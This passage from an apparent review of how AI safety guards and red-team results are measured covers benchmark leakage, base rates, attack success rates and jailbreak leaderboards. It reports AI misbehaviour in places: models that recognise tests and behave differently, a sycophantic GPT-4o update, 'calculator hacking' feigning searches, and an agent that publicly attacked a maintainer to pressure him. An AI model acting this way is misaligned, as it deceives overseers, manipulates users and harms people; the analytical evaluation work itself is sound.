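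Researchers could run a complete grid for a safety tool, as Wan and Wang did for questions about images, and then see which small sets would have found most of the failures and whether the pairwise sets did better than random ones. With 20 prompts for each of the 2,880 combinations, the test would take 57,600 prompts. Running them would be affordable, since Arena's test of agents involved about 55,000 runs. Writing and labelling them in ten languages would cost more.

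A complete grid can't show whether its designers chose the right dimensions. To find out, researchers would have to record the coverage of several equally large prompt sets, let developers fix the failures each set exposes, and wait for red teams, bounty participants and users to find new ones. If a set covered 18% of the combinations and coverage made no difference, about 18% of the later failures should fall within those combinations, after adjusting for how often people use each one. A much lower share would support those who want to add prompts. If many of the later failures fitted no combination in the grid, that would support the critics, because adding prompts within the stated range could not have found them.

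## Whether scores hold on new prompts and in daily use

If a guard catches 90% of the harmful prompts in a public set, buyers tend to expect it to catch about 90% of similar new prompts. Critics think public scores overstate the catch rate on new prompts, because developers train and tune their tools on the same material that testers use. Even an accurate score can be misleading, because daily use differs from a test.

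### How public prompts inflate a score

Leakage occurs when test prompts, or close copies of them, get into the data a tool learns from. The tool can then give the right verdict because it has memorized the prompt. Suppose a guard catches 60% of harmful prompts that are new to it, and 30% of a public test set of harmful prompts has leaked into its training data. If it gets every leaked prompt right, it will score 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). Researchers often build new safety datasets out of older ones, so a developer can train on a test set without knowing it.

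Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if the developer never trains on a test prompt. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a guard, all of which truly catch 85% of harmful prompts, and keeps the one that scores best on a public set of 200. If the versions' errors are unrelated, luck alone will give the winner a score of about 91%, but it will still catch only 85% of new harmful prompts. Versions of one guard usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but developers may tune against the same set for years.

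### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

In November 2025 Young compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Among the nine guards with published figures, it ranked first on the public prompts but fifth on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that guards have overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because benchmark prompts leaked into their training data, and wants testers to judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

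But the two groups of prompts also differ in their share of harmless prompts. The public part probably has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new part has 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A guard that calls nearly everything safe is right about nearly all the harmless prompts, so its accuracy will be much lower on the new part even if it treats harmful prompts the same way in both. These counts leave out 100 prompts, because the paper's table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The extra 100 are probably harmless prompts from the public set JailbreakBench that Young listed but did not run, since the paper's other totals work only without them.

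Young's published rates allow rough estimates of how the guards did on harmful prompts alone. These estimates are ranges because the paper doesn't show how each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
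| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point gap and Granite's smaller one more or less disappear. Qwen3Guard still loses more than 50 points and WildGuard about 40 or more, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain their results.

The guards may have scored worse on the new prompts because those prompts were harder. Young made them subtler than the public ones and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed. The guards also did badly on some prompts that had been public for years. Averaged over all the guards, the error rate was about 55% to 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench. If publication were enough for guards to learn the answers, they should have done better on those jailbreaks. Young says the study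 can't prove leakage.

A guard can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Granite was wrong about roughly half of the harmful prompts in both parts and about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of labeling it.

### Separating leakage from difficulty

To isolate leakage, a tester could write a private set to match a public one, using the same instructions, topics and mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The tester would then run both sets on recent guards and on guards trained before the public set came out. If the older guards do worse on the private set, it must be harder, because they can't have learned from either set. Any further drop among the recent guards would point to leakage or tuning. With 200 harmful prompts in each set, the tester would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one guard's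 detection rate. Detecting a fall to 85% as reliably would take about 680 in each set.

Developers can also use the auditors' test of retraining a tool on altered data. *StepGuard* (2026) describes this test for a guard that checks an agent's actions one step at a time. The paper reports that hardly any test instruction had a close copy in the training data. The developers then removed training examples whose software tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, and retrained the guard. Its scores did not fall systematically, so this kind of overlap probably explains little of its performance.

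*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) came closest to holding difficulty constant. Fomin used 18 public datasets to train simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. In the usual test, a classifier trains on part of each dataset and is scored on the rest. In the stricter version, Fomin left one whole dataset out of training, tested the classifier on it, and repeated this for every dataset. Both tests use prompts from the same datasets, so their difficulty and mix should be about the same.

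The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the classifier misordered about one pair in 11 instead of one in 250. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy fell by very different amounts on different datasets, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

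These drops can occur without any copied prompts, because a classifier can learn the style of a dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to tell which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them is enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing 14 of them barely changed the result. But the experiment shows that even a private set can overstate a tool's performance if its prompts resemble the tool's training data.

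Comparisons between unrelated test sets are harder to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a perfect F1 score for a detector from the company ProtectAI on a test that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. On 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, the same detector did worse than GuardNet's own model. But JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, whereas ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections. In Fomin's tests the detector caught none of the harmful requests, so the change of task could explain much of the difference.

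### When most traffic is harmless

Even if a tool's miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same on new prompts, a much smaller share of its alerts may be correct in daily use than in the test, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones in daily use. If 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false alarm rate of 5% will raise 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

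Most test sets hide this effect because they contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tested security tools on the Palit benchmark, where 75.8% of the 500 prompts are malicious. Palit and Woods point out that in real traffic most prompts are benign. The table applies their published rates to traffic in which 1% of prompts are malicious.

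| Tool | Accuracy on the benchmark | Alerts that were right | Accuracy at 1% malicious | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a guard | 84.8% | 87% | 57% | 2% |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 67.0% | 94% | 87% | 5% |
| Lakera Guard | 60.8% | 96% | 94% | 8% |

The accuracy ranking reverses. GPT-3.5 scored well on the benchmark because it labeled most prompts malicious, and most prompts in the benchmark were malicious. In ordinary traffic, it would block nearly half of the harmless prompts.

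The benchmark has only 121 harmless prompts, so the false alarm rates are imprecise. Lakera Guard's measured rate is 5.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 12%. Across that range, with the same detection rate, between 4% and 17% of its alerts would be correct.

The mix of prompts also complicates this study's evidence on leakage. All the dedicated tools were more accurate on an older public dataset from the company Deepset, and Palit and Woods suggest that its attacks are simpler or that developers trained on it. But about 60% of the Deepset prompts are harmless, and LLM Guard's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% even though the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 60% to 41%. Lakera Guard caught a larger share of malicious prompts, 71% compared with 50%, so easier prompts or leakage may have helped that tool.

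### Models that recognise a test

Chatbots trained to refuse are capable language models, and so are some guards and monitors. Such models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each family of proprietary models, the newest did best.

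In June 2026 OpenAI published an even clearer result for its own model GPT-5.2. According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the model identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Two of the tests were private, so keeping test items secret doesn't make them look like real use. (None of the six was a set of harmful requests like HarmBench.)

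Recognising a test distorts the score only if it changes what the model does, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem found internal activity associated with awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened it and watched how the models behaved. They warn that a model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily because nothing seems to be at stake. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested. Such interventions may have side effects, so they don't show exactly how much recognising a test changes an unaltered model's behaviour.

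Other studies look at what models write in their reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got higher safety scores. The wording of the prompts could explain this link, because a crudely harmful prompt looks like a test and is also easy to refuse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

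A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between tests and ordinary use remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. Knecht's result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of unstated awareness.

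The problem has already affected at least one release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. If a model refuses more when it recognises a test, its measured miss rate will be too low and its measured false alarm rate too high.

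A simple classifier is less likely to behave differently when tested. It gives the same text the same score in a test and in a product, and it doesn't reason about who is watching or what will happen next. It may still react to the style of test prompts, as Fomin's classifiers did, but testers can detect this by holding out whole datasets. A guard fine-tuned from a large language model to give a one-word verdict probably falls in between.

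### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure can also reach users because no test measures it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

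Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

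More prompts of the existing kinds would not have helped. The trial involved real users, but OpenAI judges such trials with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included training on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval can therefore be expected to do well in such a trial.

The case is a good argument for hands-on testing, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts are a weak warning. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

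### What monitoring finds

Once a tool is in use, its operator can review real traffic. Checking alerts shows how many are false, but estimating how many harmful prompts the tool missed requires reading a sample of the prompts it let through. With the guard in the worked case, about one in 940 of the prompts it passes is harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would find about 11 misses.

Monitoring can also find behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Failure rates also change after release. The rate of a typical category of failure varied more while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those periods. A score from launch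 week may therefore be out of date a few months later, even if the model is the same.

Incident reports cover events that are difficult to stage in a test. In one case that Anthropic treats as a warning sign, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure them into reversing the decision. A list of harmful requests wouldn't test for this, because the trigger was an ordinary rejection. But incident reports can't provide a failure rate, since nobody counts the times an agent was rejected and didn't retaliate. People who get harmful help from a model also have no reason to report it.

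### Private sets, refreshed sets and replayed conversations

Supporters of fixed sets reply that testers can keep their items private, as Gray Swan does, or replace them regularly. Both reduce leakage, but a replacement may be easier or harder than the original, so testers need to keep some old items to make scores comparable over time. Organisations can also write prompts for their own products. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how Singapore's government technology agency wrote 1,600 basic prompts around its own risks, such as unqualified advice from an official chatbot, and used attack templates to generate 33,600 more. They recommend retesting at intervals after release.

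Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI later measured the same failures in actual use, so it could check the forecasts from this method and from its "challenging prompts", fixed sets of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

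In 13 cases, the rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases. The challenging prompts predicted it in 7, which is about what chance would give. This is some of the most direct evidence that a fixed set of prompts can fail to predict daily use, though 13 cases are few. However, OpenAI chose these prompts to put models under stress, not to forecast how often ordinary users would see a failure.

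For GPT-5.4, replaying old conversations gave better forecasts in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming nothing would change, and its forecasts were no better on average. It also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies when the actual figure was 35.2, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the product closely enough. Like any sample, old conversations can miss very rare failures, and people who attack a new model may behave differently from the users in them.

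Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public chat dataset. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying WildChat predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. For six categories closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI ran all of these studies and mostly used its own models as judges, so other companies would need to repeat them on their own traffic.

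For guards, researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing the same ten or so products on a public set, a private twin and a labelled sample of real traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample would need about 20,000 prompts to include 200 harmful ones, though testers could label fewer with Berlin and Swanda's weighted sampling. If the guards ranked in the same order on all three, supporters of public sets would have a good case, even if every score fell. If the order held on the twin but changed in real traffic, leakage would not explain the change, and testers would do better to collect more realistic prompts than to keep their existing ones secret.

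## Whether red-team results can be compared

A red team adapts to a tool's responses, so it can find failures that a fixed prompt set misses. But buyers also want to know which of two tools fails less often, and red-teamers increasingly answer with attack success rates. Critics say many of these rates measure different things and can't be used to rank tools.

### How the unit changes the number

Testers can report different attack success rates for the same tool, depending on whether they count attempts or goals. If each attempt at a harmful goal independently has a 5% chance of success, the rate per attempt is 5%, but the share of goals achieved at least once is 40% after ten attempts at each goal and 92% after 50.

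Readers can't convert the share of attempts that succeed into the share of goals achieved unless they know which goals the successes came from. Suppose two tools both fail on 20% of attempts. The first fails every time on one goal in five and never on the others, while the second has an independent 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. After ten attempts at each goal, the attacker would be expected to have achieved 20% of the goals against the first tool and about 89% against the second.

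Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model had measured their success rates differently. One method's 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the other's 31% came from a single answer per request. Even if each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

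They then measured how often repetition alone succeeds, without any attack method. They sent 160 plain requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In the original study, one try had succeeded on 31% of the requests, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of 50 tries for a new jailbreak should show that it beats making the plain request 50 times.

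### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the goals, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. They set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, it would be unfair to compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, even with a larger sample.

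The second condition, measurement validity, requires that the prompts and the judge measure the intended probability. The study that supplied the 160 requests reported success rates above 80% for its "political activities" category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten requests and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

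Judges' errors can also change which system looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models produced under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 when scored by HarmBench's classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but less vulnerable when scored by OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% against 7.7%). The classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human annotator found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

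Larger differences remained when the judge changed. All eight judges rated a second attack as more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore matters most when failures are rare, as they are for the best tools. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

### What people mean by red-teaming

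Comparison is also difficult because people call very different activities "red-teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so a large number of failures could come from a single weakness. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and there was no standard for what to report.

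Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". They still saw some value in it, because in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

In December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that the participants knew of no best practices. It describes a red-team result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and says people often mistake such a result for an assurance of safety. CSET suggests testing versions of the model with and without guardrails. It also wants a way to compare how well red teams tested different systems.

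In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus less on comparable numbers than on who decides what counts as a problem. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. Red teams in military and security work also examine the organisation behind a system, and an attack success rate can't capture what they learn about it. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming as an "existence proof", in which one real failure shows that a tool can fail, whatever unit the tester uses.

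### What a failed campaign shows

Kaur offers a way to measure how much a red team's failure to break a system should reassure anyone. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence in bits:

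κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]|

One bit of reassuring evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and two bits quarter them. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a failed campaign divides the odds by nine, which is 3.17 bits. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The rates in this table are invented:

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system (*q*₁) | Chance of breaking a safe system (*q*₀) | Evidence from one failed campaign | Chance that the system is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
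|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 bits | 44% |

If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, its failure to break a system is no evidence that the system is safe. A failure by the team in the last row also provides little evidence, but in its case the reason is that it would probably have failed against an unsafe system too.

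A time limit can make a red-team campaign more informative. AISI's experts eventually broke every system they tested, but a one-hour limit would have distinguished the system they broke in ten minutes from the one that took them more than seven hours.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, the prompts aren't independent, and if the expert has overlooked an approach, all hundred will probably lack it. A second trial requires someone else to start again without seeing the first expert's results, or an automated attack to restart with a new random seed. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the measure in their own favour by counting prompts as trials. If, for example, 40 people made the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers, those attempts would count as at most 40 trials, and fewer if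 the people shared ideas.

Public competitions provide many separate testers, but most are not very effective. Only 26% of participants in Gray Swan's competition broke any of the 26 models. If a typical participant has at most a 26% chance of breaking an unsafe model, their failure to break a model gives at most about 0.4 bits of evidence that it is safe, even if nobody breaks a safe one.

To estimate *q*₁, the team has to run the same campaign against a system known to be unsafe. Without this reference, a failed campaign could mean that the system is strong or that the team is weak. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their red teams break them. CSET's unguarded version would be too easy a reference for a safety tool, because a team needs little skill to get harmful answers from a model without guardrails. An older version of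 the tool, with a weakness the team hasn't heard about, would be a better reference.

One campaign against the reference isn't enough to measure *q*₁. If a team breaks the reference in nine of ten campaigns, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, with *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17 bits. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system that is known to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for *q*₀, which gives a cautious value for the evidence. If the target behaves better because it recognises the test, even that value may be too high.

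### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Supporters of comparison reply that testers can give every system the same attacks and report the results in a common unit. FAR.AI did this in July 2026, using dollars as the unit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes running 1,500 attacks on four models. Each attack combined techniques from a list of 67, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

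The team assembled 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Language models generated the requests, and outside experts reviewed half of them. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

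| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three, and it applies only to attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried. The number of jailbreaks depended heavily on how the attacks were chosen. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The two weaker models ranked in the same order under both sets of attacks, and both sets were most successful in the same domains. This agreement is encouraging, but both sets drew on the same 67 techniques.

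Even a dollar figure depends on how the tester defines cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who tests one idea at a time and stops at the first success would spend $206, or $954 without the cheap first check. All of these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

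FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes in a sample that people checked. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would have an average measured rate of only 67%. The judge can't miss that many successes for every attack, because it identified ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, its errors weaken the finding that none of the four models had one. There is also evidence of real protection in biology, where the developers' services blocked at least 80% of plain requests before they reached the model.

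Timm and colleagues left attacks that adapt to the target for later versions, because such attacks are often more complex and expensive. The leaderboard is therefore closer to a large fixed prompt set built from red-teamers' knowledge than to a red-team campaign, and FAR.AI itself calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 either, although AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's test, so the two teams may have faced different versions. But a buyer who relied on FAR.AI's result alone would have overestimated how well GPT-5.5 resisted experts.

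### The same attacks on eight safety classifiers

Even when systems are tested under the same conditions, their ranking can change with the task. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues reported sending the same attacks to eight systems that screen text, with 100 cases per condition. The systems included TypeSafe AI's classifier Jev, two classifiers from Meta, and general-purpose models.

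Jev was the hardest to fool when screening for harmful requests. Under one attack, it let through 9% of the requests it had previously blocked, compared with 56% for GPT-6 Astra, though Li and colleagues say letting them through wasn't necessarily a mistake. Jev did much worse on phishing emails. It detected 62% of them before any attack, compared with 77% to 81% for three GLM models, and attacks then made it miss up to 29% of those it had detected. Jev also raised the most false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests, while the general-purpose models flagged 9% to 17%. The highest attack success rate in the study was against Meta's Llama Guard 3, which missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

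These attack success rates include only the cases that a tool caught before the attack. If Jev catches 62 of 100 phishing emails and an attack gets 29% of those 62 through, Jev still catches 44. A tool that caught only 20 before the attack could have an attack success rate of zero and still miss 80. Buyers therefore need the detection rate under attack as well as the attack success rate.

Li and colleagues also ran an attack that adapted to each system's answers. Out of 50 requests, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

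### Turning findings into regression tests

A developer can save an attack that worked, fix the weakness and rerun the attack on every later version of the tool. Software engineers call this a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has returned. Singh and colleagues describe four usual steps in a red-teaming exercise, the last of which includes testing future models. Others can reuse the findings too, as in an exercise described by Feffer and colleagues, from which Anthropic released 38,961 attacks to help others test their models.

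Exact copies of attacks soon become less useful because developers tend to block widely circulated prompts. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each finding into a template that can generate new versions. These versions test whether a fix works beyond the original wording, though they no longer adapt to the tool.

Saved attacks are easy to rerun and test for failures that really occurred, but they are a poor way to compare tools. Suppose two tools fail independently, each on 5% of a large pool of attacks. In a test built from the first tool's failures, attacks succeed against the first tool 100% of the time and against the second about 5% of the time. Once the first tool's developer fixes those failures, its attack success rate on the test drops to 0% and it looks safer than the second, even if it still fails on many attacks outside the test. Saved failures can also be poor forecasts, as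 OpenAI's "challenging prompts" were.

Saved prompts also lose information about the person who wrote them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) warn that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. A question about medication doses might be harmless from a nurse but alarming after an hour of conversation about despair. A tester who saves only the last message can't check whether the tool responds differently in these two cases.

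Some findings never become tests because the developer doesn't hear about them. AI Frontiers points out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

### Repeating a campaign

Independent teams could settle much of the dispute by repeating the same red-team campaign. They would need the same tools, time limit, access and written definition of success, and they couldn't share notes until everyone had finished. One tool should have a known weakness, to show whether each team can find one. Half the teams should start with one tool and half with the other, since people learn from the first system they attack. The people who check the apparent successes shouldn't know which tool produced each answer.

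Teams could differ greatly in speed and still agree on how much harder one tool is to break than another. If one team breaks tool A in two hours and tool B in six, while another needs ten hours and thirty, the second team takes five times as long, but both take three times as long to break B as A. Buyers could then rely on one team's times to compare tools, but not on times from different teams.

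The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If two tools were equally hard to break, the chance that six independent teams would all find the same one harder would be about 3%. At 40 hours for each team and tool, the comparison would take 480 hours, less than a third of the time that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's newer classifiers. Teams that ran out of time on both tools couldn't rank them, so the organisers would need a few spare teams or a longer time limit.

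If the teams mostly ranked the tools in the same order, critics would have to accept that red-teaming can rank tools under stated conditions. If the rankings varied by team, buyers would do better to use red-team reports as lists of weaknesses to fix. Researchers could also run FAR.AI's attacks on the same tools to see whether fixed attacks produce the same ranking as people who adapt their attacks.
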